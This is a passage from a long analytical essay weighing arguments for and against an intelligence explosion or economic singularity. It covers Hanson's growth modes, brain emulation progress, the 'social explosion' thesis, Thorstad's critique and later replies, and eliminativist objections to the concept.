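Hanson found a similar possibility in historical data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three periods of exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years, instead of the smooth hyperbola that Kremer and Roodman used.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
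| Industry | 6.3 years |

Farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. After another jump of this size, output would double every one to two weeks. Output had grown by a factor of a few hundred under each mode of growth before the next took over, so Hanson thought a new mode might appear within a century.

Hanson's model predicts decades of steady growth before a jump, and growth never becomes infinite, so the recent slowdown that is a problem for hyperbolic models does not count against it. This also makes the model hard to test, because steady growth fits both an approaching jump and no jump. Hanson himself called the inference weak. It relies on two past transitions, which are a very small sample, and on estimates of ancient output that depend largely on guesses about population.

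### Arguments for and against explosive growth

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) sorts the models by whether AI is used to produce goods or to do research. In goods production, AI lets capital "self-replicate", since machines can make more machines without additional workers. This generally raises growth and reduces labour's share of income. In research, AI lets capital "self-improve", which raises growth further. Trammell and Korinek conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both, but none of the models shows that anyone will build it.

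Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or roughly 30 per cent a year. The first of their three reasons to think so is that AI workers would restore increasing returns to scale. Twice as many workers with twice as much capital can produce twice as much using existing methods, and they also discover better methods, so output more than doubles. The feedback in Kremer's model worked the same way but broke down when birth rates fell, whereas companies can use extra income to add more AI workers.

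Their second reason is that the AI workforce could grow very quickly, because copying a trained system takes far less time than raising and educating a person. The third is that automating many tasks in a short period would itself produce a burst of growth, as in the example of the 100 tasks, even if growth slowed afterwards.

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to this argument, including regulation, shortages of physical inputs, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. They consider most unlikely to be decisive alone. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They are least sure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how tightly physical inputs would limit production, how fast automation could proceed and how much superhuman ability would be worth.

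That position is easier to defend than a forecast from Nordhaus's trends or Hanson's modes, because it makes the outcome depend on a specific ability. The US data show that machines did not broadly replace labour in the past, but not what would happen if they could.

### Either explosion without the other

An economic singularity does not require superintelligence. If cheap robots of ordinary ability could build more robots, output would grow rapidly as their number rose, even if their abilities never improved.

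An intelligence explosion could also happen without an economic one. Machines might become far better than people at designing AI while construction, farming and nursing still needed human hands. These weak links might limit output to a modest rise. Basil Halperin and colleagues (2024) have examined whether an intelligence explosion would cause an economic one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites their work and applies the elasticity of substitution to AI research itself, with computing power in place of capital. The elasticity for AI research could be above 1 while the elasticity for the whole economy is below 1, or the reverse.

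An economic singularity and an intelligence explosion would also leave different evidence. Nordhaus expected people to have enough warning of an economic singularity to prepare for it, which is reasonable if machines spread through the economy over decades. But if AI improved itself within a few laboratories over several months, its effects on wages, capital and output might appear in the statistics only after the explosion was over. Normal economic growth is therefore good evidence that no economic singularity has begun, but poor evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is near.

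## Enhanced humans, emulated brains and societies of machines

Good's argument starts with a machine that designs its own successor, but other accounts of a coming explosion start with people who edit their own genes, people whose brains run as software, or people who work among vast numbers of AI agents.

| Variety | Quantity | Mechanism | Discontinuity | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
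| Biointelligence explosion | Human intelligence | More intelligent people make better edits to their own genomes | Posthumans succeed present-day humans | Time to make an edit and find out whether it worked |
| Emulation economy | Number and speed of emulated workers | Owners copy emulations, which earn the money for more copies | Emulations do nearly all the work, and output doubles within months or less | Time an emulation takes to earn the price of another's hardware |
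| Social explosion | Joint ability of people and AI agents | Individuals combine into groups that can do what no member could | A new kind of collective intelligence, as after language or writing | Not specified |

### Editing the genome

*The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes two ways people could raise their intelligence and then use the gain to raise it again. In the first, parents choose their children's genes, initially by screening embryos and later by editing them. The children grow up more intelligent and make better choices for their own children.

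Each round of this loop lasts a human generation. If every generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, as in Chalmers's example, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations, or about 1,200 years at 25 years each. Pearce expects this route to take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years" and says it would not be a "BioSingularity".

The intelligence explosion he describes depends on the second route, in which adults edit the genes in their own bodies. These "biohackers" would start with single genes and work up to hundreds, using each improvement to plan the next without waiting for children to grow up.

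But finding out whether an edit worked could take almost as long. Pearce concedes that proper trials would take decades in such a long-lived species, and that they would be hard to run because almost everyone is genetically unique. If each trial took 20 years, 49 rounds would take 980 years. One-year rounds would reduce the total to 49 years, but people would have to skip the trials, which Pearce expects biohackers to do.

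Pearce's own example shows what they might miss. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests a second edit to dull the pain, and admits that the complications would multiply as people combined more edits.

His weakest assumption is his hope that computer simulations will catch such problems in advance. To predict how an edit would change an adult's thinking, a simulation would have to model the brain in much of the detail that emulation requires. If computers could do that, they would probably also be doing most of the work of improvement. Machines can also test changes to their own software much faster than people can test changes to their bodies.

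Pearce doubts that machines will overtake people, because he thinks that digital computers are not conscious and that full superintelligence requires consciousness. He expects people to absorb AI as a tool. Even if he is right about consciousness, an unconscious machine could still design better machines, so his argument doesn't show that people would have longer to enhance themselves before machines overtake them.

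### Copying a brain

Emulation would avoid the slow pace of biology by moving the brain into a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

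Making one takes three kinds of work:

1. **Recording.** Researchers measure the activity of neurons in living brains to learn how each type responds to its inputs.
2. **Mapping.** They preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices or swell it with a gel, photograph it finely enough to see each synapse (a connection between neurons), and trace the wiring. This destroys the brain.
3. **Running.** They build a model from both sets of data and connect it to a real or simulated body.

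Progress has been fastest in mapping, and mostly in small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by late 2025 | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, about ten times | Basic movement in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete brains of both sexes | Responses of circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Eye movements and reactions to moving scenes |
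| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Networks of human size, without any real person's wiring |

Even in the human cubic millimetre, which contains about 16,000 identified cells, researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 neurons. Recording neural activity is further behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once while telling each one apart, even in the worm.

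The cost of mapping neurons has fallen from about $16,500 each for the first worm to about $100 each in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the report, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that this would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. Schons thinks emulating a human brain is likely to be possible within the next few decades.

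Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating a human brain. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have shown that the supercomputer JUPITER can run a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cerebral cortex. But a network on the scale of a brain does not necessarily work like one. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who says that researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain". Researchers lack the measurements they would need to do that.

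### The fly that walked

A dispute in 2026 showed how easily people can mistake a simulation for an emulation. In early March, a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly. According to Carboncopies, a brain-emulation organisation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Within days, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly more modestly as a work in progress and "a first step". The team had connected existing models of a fly's brain and body. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists asked how the brain could control the body when the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord.

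Researchers at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained artificial networks between the two until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the walking can't be evidence that the model reproduces a fly's brain. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but criticised the experiment for lacking controls, such as randomly rewired worm neurons. One pointed out that worm circuits produce rhythms, which walking also needs, so the wiring might have contributed to the walking.

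A convincing test would therefore have to rely on the wiring to produce the behavior. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes this approach, using an untrained model built from a wiring map that includes the nerve cord.

Learning is a bigger gap in brain emulation than walking. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, but not how synapses change over hours and days. To find out, they would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly, but the methods that show a whole brain's synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue. Most models therefore keep the connections fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories, which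 would make it useless as a researcher.

### Hanson's economy

An emulation that could learn would be a worker its owner could copy. Suppose each emulation earns enough in a year, after running costs, to buy the hardware for another. If the owners reinvest all the earnings, the number of emulations doubles every year. This growth doesn't require any emulation to be more intelligent than the person it came from. If emulated engineers also make the hardware cheaper, each doubling takes less time, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion.

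Owners could also run emulations faster. One emulation running at ten times human speed needs about as much computing power as ten running at normal speed, but it finishes sooner when each step of the work depends on the one before, as in a long proof.

Hanson worked out the consequences in a 1994 essay and in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects firms to copy the few hundred most productive people billions of times. Because anyone can make another copy, competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running an emulation. Ordinary people can't live on such wages, but those who own shares or property become rich as the economy grows.

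Wages exploded in Nordhaus's simulation because the number of workers was fixed. In Hanson's economy, labour multiplies as fast as capital does.

Hanson guesses that output would double about every month, a jump comparable to those between his earlier growth modes. He expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a person, so a month would feel like more than 80 years to it. The era might last only a calendar year or two before something else replaced it.

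The first emulations would be far too expensive for this. The LessWrong post estimates that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, mainly to hold the state of all its synapses in memory. At a typical 20,000 chips each, the AI chips it projects worldwide for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations if they did nothing else. These figures are rough and come partly from an appendix that the author says Claude mostly wrote.

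Even at $10,000 per chip, the hardware for one emulation would cost $200 million. If the emulation earned $200,000 a year after running costs, it would take 1,000 years to pay for a copy. Hardware would have to become about 1,000 times cheaper for the number of emulations to double every year, and about 12,000 times cheaper for it to double every month. At the long-run rate of one doubling of computing per dollar every 18 months, those reductions would take about 15 and 20 years, respectively.

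Cost is a reason for delay, but a more serious problem is Hanson's assumption that emulations will come before any other kind of AI that can do most human jobs. Language models have made this unlikely. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that even superintelligent AI would probably need at least a year to produce a human emulation, because growing neurons for experiments, testing the method on mice and preparing the tissue all take time. By then, AI systems would already be doing the work that firms would have wanted emulations to do.

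Hanson's argument about wages could still apply in that case, because it requires only that firms can copy workers cheaply. Emulation would also still support Chalmers's premise that human-level machines are possible, whatever arrives first. But the delay would remove the reason to expect emulations to cause the break in history.

### Many minds instead of one

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a short article in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of one mind that improves itself until it dominates the world. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, while individual brains stayed much the same. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people pass on knowledge, so nobody had to rediscover it all. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions do things that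 no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing how they helped to run the economy.

On this view, AI is the next step in the series, because language models learn from the written record of all that communication. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same.

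Their main experimental evidence comes from a study that two of them co-wrote. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, gave 8,262 problems to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and to ordinary models. They then used another AI model to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by its answer or a clash between two points of view. After allowing for length, questions with answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 than in that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base.

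Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation helps by strengthening an internal feature that one small model uses when expressing surprise in conversation. The model's accuracy rose. They also trained small models on an arithmetic game, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. Conversational habits became more common even though they weren't rewarded. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, especially early in training.

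These experiments are good evidence that back-and-forth reasoning helps, although some of what the judge counted as conversation may be ordinary self-checking. They are much weaker evidence for a social explosion, because all the "voices" came from a single model. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, a single machine can have some of the advantages of a group, which makes a lone superintelligence more plausible.

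The historical argument also doesn't address speed. Language and writing changed what people could do, but they took thousands of years to do so, and Evans and colleagues give no reason why the next transition should take decades rather than centuries. They also deny that intelligence is a single quantity, and offer no other measure whose growth could accelerate. Their account is closer to Turchin's metasystem transition than to the three-part definition of a singularity hypothesis. They write that the explosion is in a sense "already here", which is hard to test without a quantity to measure.

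Their opponents don't all expect a single mind. Forethought's software explosion could come from many thousands of copies of an AI system working together in one company. The two sides disagree more about whether people would remain necessary. The social account assumes they would, and this is its weakest assumption. A city can't grow without its inhabitants, but agents that copy themselves and exchange messages in fractions of a second might work better without waiting for a human reply.

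Evans and colleagues propose institutions in which AI systems and people check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. If that is right, an institution could keep working after AI agents had taken over every role, so good institutions alone would not keep people involved.

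## The case against sustained explosive growth

An intelligence explosion requires growth that speeds up and then continues for a long time. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes this assumption but accepts almost everything else for the sake of argument, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. Earlier critics had usually attacked one of those two points. He thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false, though he allows that others may disagree.

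The version of the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad attacks requires machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two defenders he cites, set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, so a burst of progress that stopped at twice the human level would not count. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the hypothesis and then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom do not overcome them.

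### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. Its defenders therefore need strong evidence, and showing that such growth is physically possible is not enough. For example, someone who initially gives the hypothesis a 1 per cent chance needs evidence 99 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, just to reach even odds.

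The starting probability is hard to choose because the historical record supports more than one. A commenter on Nicholas Kruus's *Summary* of the paper cited Roodman's fit to argue that long-run economic growth has followed a hyperbola, so it would not be extraordinary for the pattern to continue. But Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that while growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, growth in output per person in the leading economies has been constant for the last 150 years. Acceleration looks much less surprising to someone who starts from the longer period.

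The same dispute came up under another summary of the paper, by Riley Harris. A commenter, apparently Thorstad, replied that economies have moved from slower to faster growth, but that growth did not accelerate within any of these periods. This is close to Hanson's account of growth in steps. The commenter added that the paper is about machine intelligence and that economists can settle the economic question themselves.

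It is fair to demand strong evidence from Good, who wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from an ultraintelligent machine. The demand is less forceful against someone who gives an explosion, say, a one in five chance. It also doesn't establish what the starting probability should be, so most of the case depends on Thorstad's other four reasons.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, but later ones are deeper and warier, so each takes longer. He gives three examples:

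| Field | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1950s to 2000s | New US-approved drugs per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 to less than 1 |
| Farming | 1971 to 1991 | Research spending in developed countries rose by over 60%, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15% |
| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | Research productivity fell 18-fold |

The figure for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. Moore's law held throughout the period only because companies and governments kept putting more people and money into the research.

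Transistor counts doubled about 21 times during the 43 years of the 18-fold fall. Spread evenly, the fall means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. A human workforce grows slowly, so increases of that size are hard to sustain. They would be easy to sustain if each doubling of computing power also doubled the number of AI researchers, although those researchers would need more than computing power to do their work.

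Thorstad expects machines to face the same problem as people because the difficulty comes from the discoveries that remain, not from who is looking for them. He allows one exception. Research has become harder partly because people have to learn more before they can contribute, and machines can store far more knowledge. He is right that better researchers would still use up the easy discoveries first, but more researchers can still make more discoveries, even when each one is harder to make. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about the progress from a fixed amount of research, not about how much research AI could supply.

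Falling research productivity alone therefore doesn't show that progress would slow down. One commenter on Harris's summary pointed out that Erdil and Besiroglu's growth models produce hyperbolic growth even though ideas become harder to find in them. The person who replied, who again appears to be Thorstad, agreed that diminishing returns are not decisive, since one can always assume that research effort grows faster, but reasonably added that anyone who assumes this should argue for it.

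El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, looks for diminishing returns in AI itself by comparing research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is poor evidence because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit, whatever happens to research productivity.

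### Bottlenecks

Thorstad applies Aghion and colleagues' argument about essential tasks to algorithms. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing and the other tenth can't shrink at all, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. Making the nine-tenths run 1,000 times as fast already makes the whole algorithm 9.9 times as fast, so further work on that part would add almost no speed.

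The same arithmetic applies to a research project that takes ten months, nine for writing code and one for training a model. If AI writes the code instantly, the project still takes a month. Thorstad adds that better hardware depends on mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and that nobody should expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

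Critics of the paper replied that able researchers find ways around bottlenecks. In the example, they might learn the same thing from a week-long training run. One commenter on Harris's summary argued that the main inputs to AI research can partly replace one another. A company short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that learn from less. Another asked why bottlenecks had not stopped machines from becoming superhuman at chess and Go.

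The example of games shows that bottlenecks need not keep machines below a given level, but it doesn't show that progress would be fast. Substitution is a better reply, because the tenfold limit applies only while the slow tenth stays the same, but it works less well for steps that have to happen in the physical world. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated an ideal researcher who always chose the most promising experiment. When each experiment took 100 times as long, the researcher took about 95 times as long to finish. Tests of software can be much quicker, though.

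Thorstad is inconsistent about the effect of bottlenecks. He first says that one is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says that one would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. Only the first claim follows from the arithmetic. A tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would be a very large change, even if a bottleneck prevented any further increase.

### Physical limits

Thorstad uses Moore's law to show how physical limits stop fast growth. Packing more transistors into the same area requires more power, which may overheat the circuit. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad says the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which makes them hard to manufacture and exposes them to quantum effects. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles. Engineers may get round some of them, but growth would probably slow while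 they tried.

Few people on either side expect infinite intelligence, so the dispute is about how far away the limits are. The end of Moore's law is weak evidence of how close they are, because the law concerns only how many transistors fit on a chip. Companies can also buy more chips, design chips for one kind of calculation, or find algorithms that need fewer calculations. A commenter on Kruus's summary objected that rising energy use would matter only if it outpaced the growth in computing, and claimed that it had not.

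Physical limits are a good argument against infinite growth but a poor one against a large finite gain. Forethought's very rough estimates leave room for a trillionfold improvement in software and a millionfold improvement in chip technology. Even if both were a thousand times too high, software could still improve a billionfold and chips a thousandfold. Physical limits are also a good argument against an explosion within days that needs new factories or power stations, which take years to build.

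### Computing power and performance

Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion. Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who says they did has to explain what "intelligent" means and why a few more such increases would give a machine extraordinary powers.

He also cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows "sublinearly" with computing power, so doubling computing power less than doubles intelligence.

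The computer scientist Ed Felten had made a similar argument on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, even though computing power grew exponentially. Some readers objected that a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in quality, and he replied to them in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018).

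The objection depends on the Elo system used for chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent should score 64 per cent of the points in a match, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated 400 points higher should score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points higher should score a hundred. Ratings therefore measure the odds on a logarithmic scale. Felten put the historical gain at about 50 points a year, which multiplies a player's odds against an opponent whose rating stays fixed by ten every eight years.

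Felten answered that changing the scale can turn any straight line into an exponential curve, or the reverse, so the question is which scale is natural. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before this debate and use it to sort human players into classes that are each 200 points wide. A reader responded that chess only ranks players from worse to better, so every numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess but thought other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program mislabels.

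Measured by the odds of winning, Thorstad is still right that performance grows more slowly than computing power. According to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, chess programs gain 30 to 60 points each time their hardware doubles, which raises the odds by 19 to 41 per cent. A 33-million-fold increase in hardware, or 25 doublings, would add 750 to 1,500 points and multiply the odds by between 75 and 5,600.

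But he wrongly concludes from this that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster than exponential growth in computing power. That is true if intelligence follows the logarithm of computing power, as chess ratings roughly do, but not if it follows the square root, which is also sublinear. The square root of a quantity that doubles every two years doubles every four years, so it still grows exponentially. The odds of winning at chess also grow exponentially, doubling every four to eight years if each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 rating points.

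The rate for chess programs is not a general law either. AI Impacts estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points, several times what a chess program gains from doubled hardware. This is a very rough calculation from the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, but it suggests that the benefit of more hardware depends on the method that uses it.

Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. In 2018 Felten cited research that put the ceiling at a rating of about 3600 and expected progress to level off within a few years. Chess programs have since reached ratings above 3600, according to the University at Buffalo, so the estimate may have been slightly low. The ceiling in chess is weak evidence about AI research, where nobody knows what perfect work would be.

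Thorstad also considers large language models, whose errors fall smoothly but at a diminishing rate as developers add data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and he accepts that one or more such jumps could in theory lead to superintelligence, though nobody has shown that this is likely. He invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially and says that nobody has offered a plausible one. The research organisation METR now tracks at least one candidate, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

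### The criticism of Chalmers

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this comparison is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Restating the example purely in terms of design ability doesn't help, because Turing may have been far better than average at design rather than slightly better, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything at all.

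These criticisms succeed against the example, which can't support a claim about dozens of later steps, but they don't show that the proportionality thesis is false. Chalmers's argument from a single self-amplifying ability, such as programming, avoids the confusion with intelligence, but it still needs evidence that each gain in the ability leads to another at least as large. Getting that evidence would require measuring returns over many stages of AI research.

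Thorstad's case is also less effective against Chalmers's conclusion than against Bostrom's model. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from AI+ to superintelligence. A hundredfold gain over 30 years requires steady growth of about 17 per cent a year. Such growth could still run into diminishing returns, but Thorstad's warnings about hyperbolic growth don't apply to it. Chalmers had also excluded some of the obstacles by counting shortages of energy and money as defeaters.

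### The criticism of Bostrom

Thorstad thinks some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting rapid improvement near the human level plausibly support a temporary burst, but not sustained growth. He dismisses others, such as the possibility that a single software insight completes the design, as restating the hypothesis without evidence. Both criticisms are fair, because listing ways to make one large improvement doesn't show that an unbroken series of them would follow.

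Thorstad's most specific criticism is of Bostrom's assumption that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a machine, falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom supported this by supposing that constant design effort would double a system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold, and that a chip's capacity is not the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

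The 18-fold increase in research effort from 1971 to 2014 weakens Bostrom's model less than it seems to, because recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of capacity, not to double it. Capacity rose about 3-million-fold over the same period, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. Recalcitrance therefore fell roughly in proportion to 1/I^0.8, where I is capacity, while Bostrom had assumed 1/I. If machines supplied all the design effort in proportion to their capacity, growth would follow dI/dt = I^1.8 instead of I², and capacity would still reach infinity at a finite date.

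The difference between capacity and intelligence is a much more serious problem. If each doubling of capacity adds only a fixed amount to intelligence, as it roughly does to a chess rating, then the effort per unit of intelligence rose 18-fold. On that scale, Thorstad is right that recalcitrance increased, which defeats Bostrom's historical evidence that each successive machine would more easily make a more intelligent one. But twice as much hardware can also run twice as many AI researchers, even if none becomes more intelligent. The history of chips does not rule out a rapidly growing workforce of AI researchers, which could supply much more design effort.

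### What remains possible

In 2025 the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson published a direct reply, *Rebooting the singularity*. They define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI can contribute to AI research, and they distinguish a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and that the objections to it are less convincing. For the strong version, they offer evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

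In the discussion of Kirk-Giannini's paper, a reader objected to counting each copy of an AI system as another researcher, because identical copies bring no new ideas or training. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company able to copy an imaginary engineer, Ava, might do better than one that hired more people, since each new recruit would tend to be less talented than the last. The reader agreed that a few Avas would increase output almost in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed only by Avas to have all her blind spots. Neither offered measurements, so it remains unsettled how quickly the benefit of copying declines.

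*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, takes a similar position to Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

A simple calculation shows how large a limited acceleration could be. Suppose AI makes a field's research ten times as productive at once, and a bottleneck prevents any further speed-up. Suppose too that research productivity halves with every ten years' worth of progress, about the rate for chips, and that nobody adds more researchers. Progress would then slow down from the first day:

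| Years after the speed-up | Total progress, in years at the old pace | Current pace compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 5.9 times |
| 3 | 16 | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 30 | 1.3 times |

This example is not an explosion in Thorstad's sense, because the pace falls throughout. Yet the first three years bring as much progress as 16 years at the old pace. For chips, that would mean about eight doublings, or a 256-fold gain, compared with a less than threefold gain in three years at the old pace.

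Thorstad's case therefore rules out much less than the title of his paper suggests. It makes growth to infinity implausible, along with a rise to hundreds of times the human level within days. It also shows that a period of fast growth is not enough to establish a long explosion. But it does not rule out several years of very rapid progress, or superintelligence that arrives over decades.

Thorstad thinks the difference between the strong and weak versions matters for estimates of danger. If machines improve more slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and people have time to react, so a single system is less likely to take control of the world. Those who still expect a catastrophe then have to show how less powerful machines could cause one. But Kirk-Giannini and Davidson consider the weak version nearly as worrying as the strong one.

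They also disagree about how much growth would cause a break in history. In the discussion of Kruus's summary, a reply apparently from Thorstad compared a short acceleration to the growth of world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a discontinuity. Another commenter answered that the break would come when people were no longer the most intelligent beings, which might take only a few days of rapid growth. On that view, where the growth starts matters more than how long it lasts. A tenfold gain might change little if it began far below the human level, but could leave machines making the decisions that people make now if it began just below it.

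## Is a singularity a scientific hypothesis?

Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is false, so he at least treats it as a claim that evidence can count against. Other critics think the concept is too confused to test, or that people believe in a singularity on faith.

### The trilemma

Eliminativism about the singularity is the view that people should drop the concept. The main argument for it dates from 2023. It targets anyone who believes that a singularity will probably happen soon and that people should act now to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. The argument is a trilemma, which leaves the believer three options and tries to show that all of them are bad:

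1. The word is literal, and some quantity will become infinite. Infinities appear in equations but probably never in nature, so no such singularity will happen.
2. The word is a metaphor for a radical change in human life. Believers then usually rely on the past acceleration of technology, but the same data fit an S-curve that levels off.
3. The word has no meaning. Claims about a singularity then have no meaning either, and nothing could refute them.

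One of the eliminativists' examples of a false infinity is water going down a drain. The water circles at a speed inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so the formula gives an infinite speed at the centre, which no real water reaches. The formula is still accurate over most of the basin, and it correctly predicts a whirlpool. It fails only near the centre, because it leaves out friction within the water, which becomes important there. Similarly, a model that wrongly predicts infinite machine intelligence could still be right in predicting a thousandfold rise.

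Chalmers takes roughly this position. His conclusion, that machines will far exceed the most intelligent person, is imprecise, but it is a literal claim about a finite amount. It therefore doesn't follow, as eliminativists object, that he has only the metaphor left once he gives up a literal infinity.

The S-curve objection is a problem for Kurzweil, but much less of one for Good and Chalmers, whose arguments don't rest on a trend. Eliminativists find it hard to imagine an alternative as influential as the argument from acceleration, although Good's argument had been in print for almost sixty years.

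A curve can be scientific even if another curve fits the same data, because people can wait for the dates at which the two diverge, as Modis did. Eliminativists prefer the S-curve because they consider it a natural law, like the growth of a species that fills its niche. But when later data contradict an S-curve, they say the fitting program, the forecaster or the data may be at fault. Defending the law this way makes it as hard to refute as the claims they criticise.

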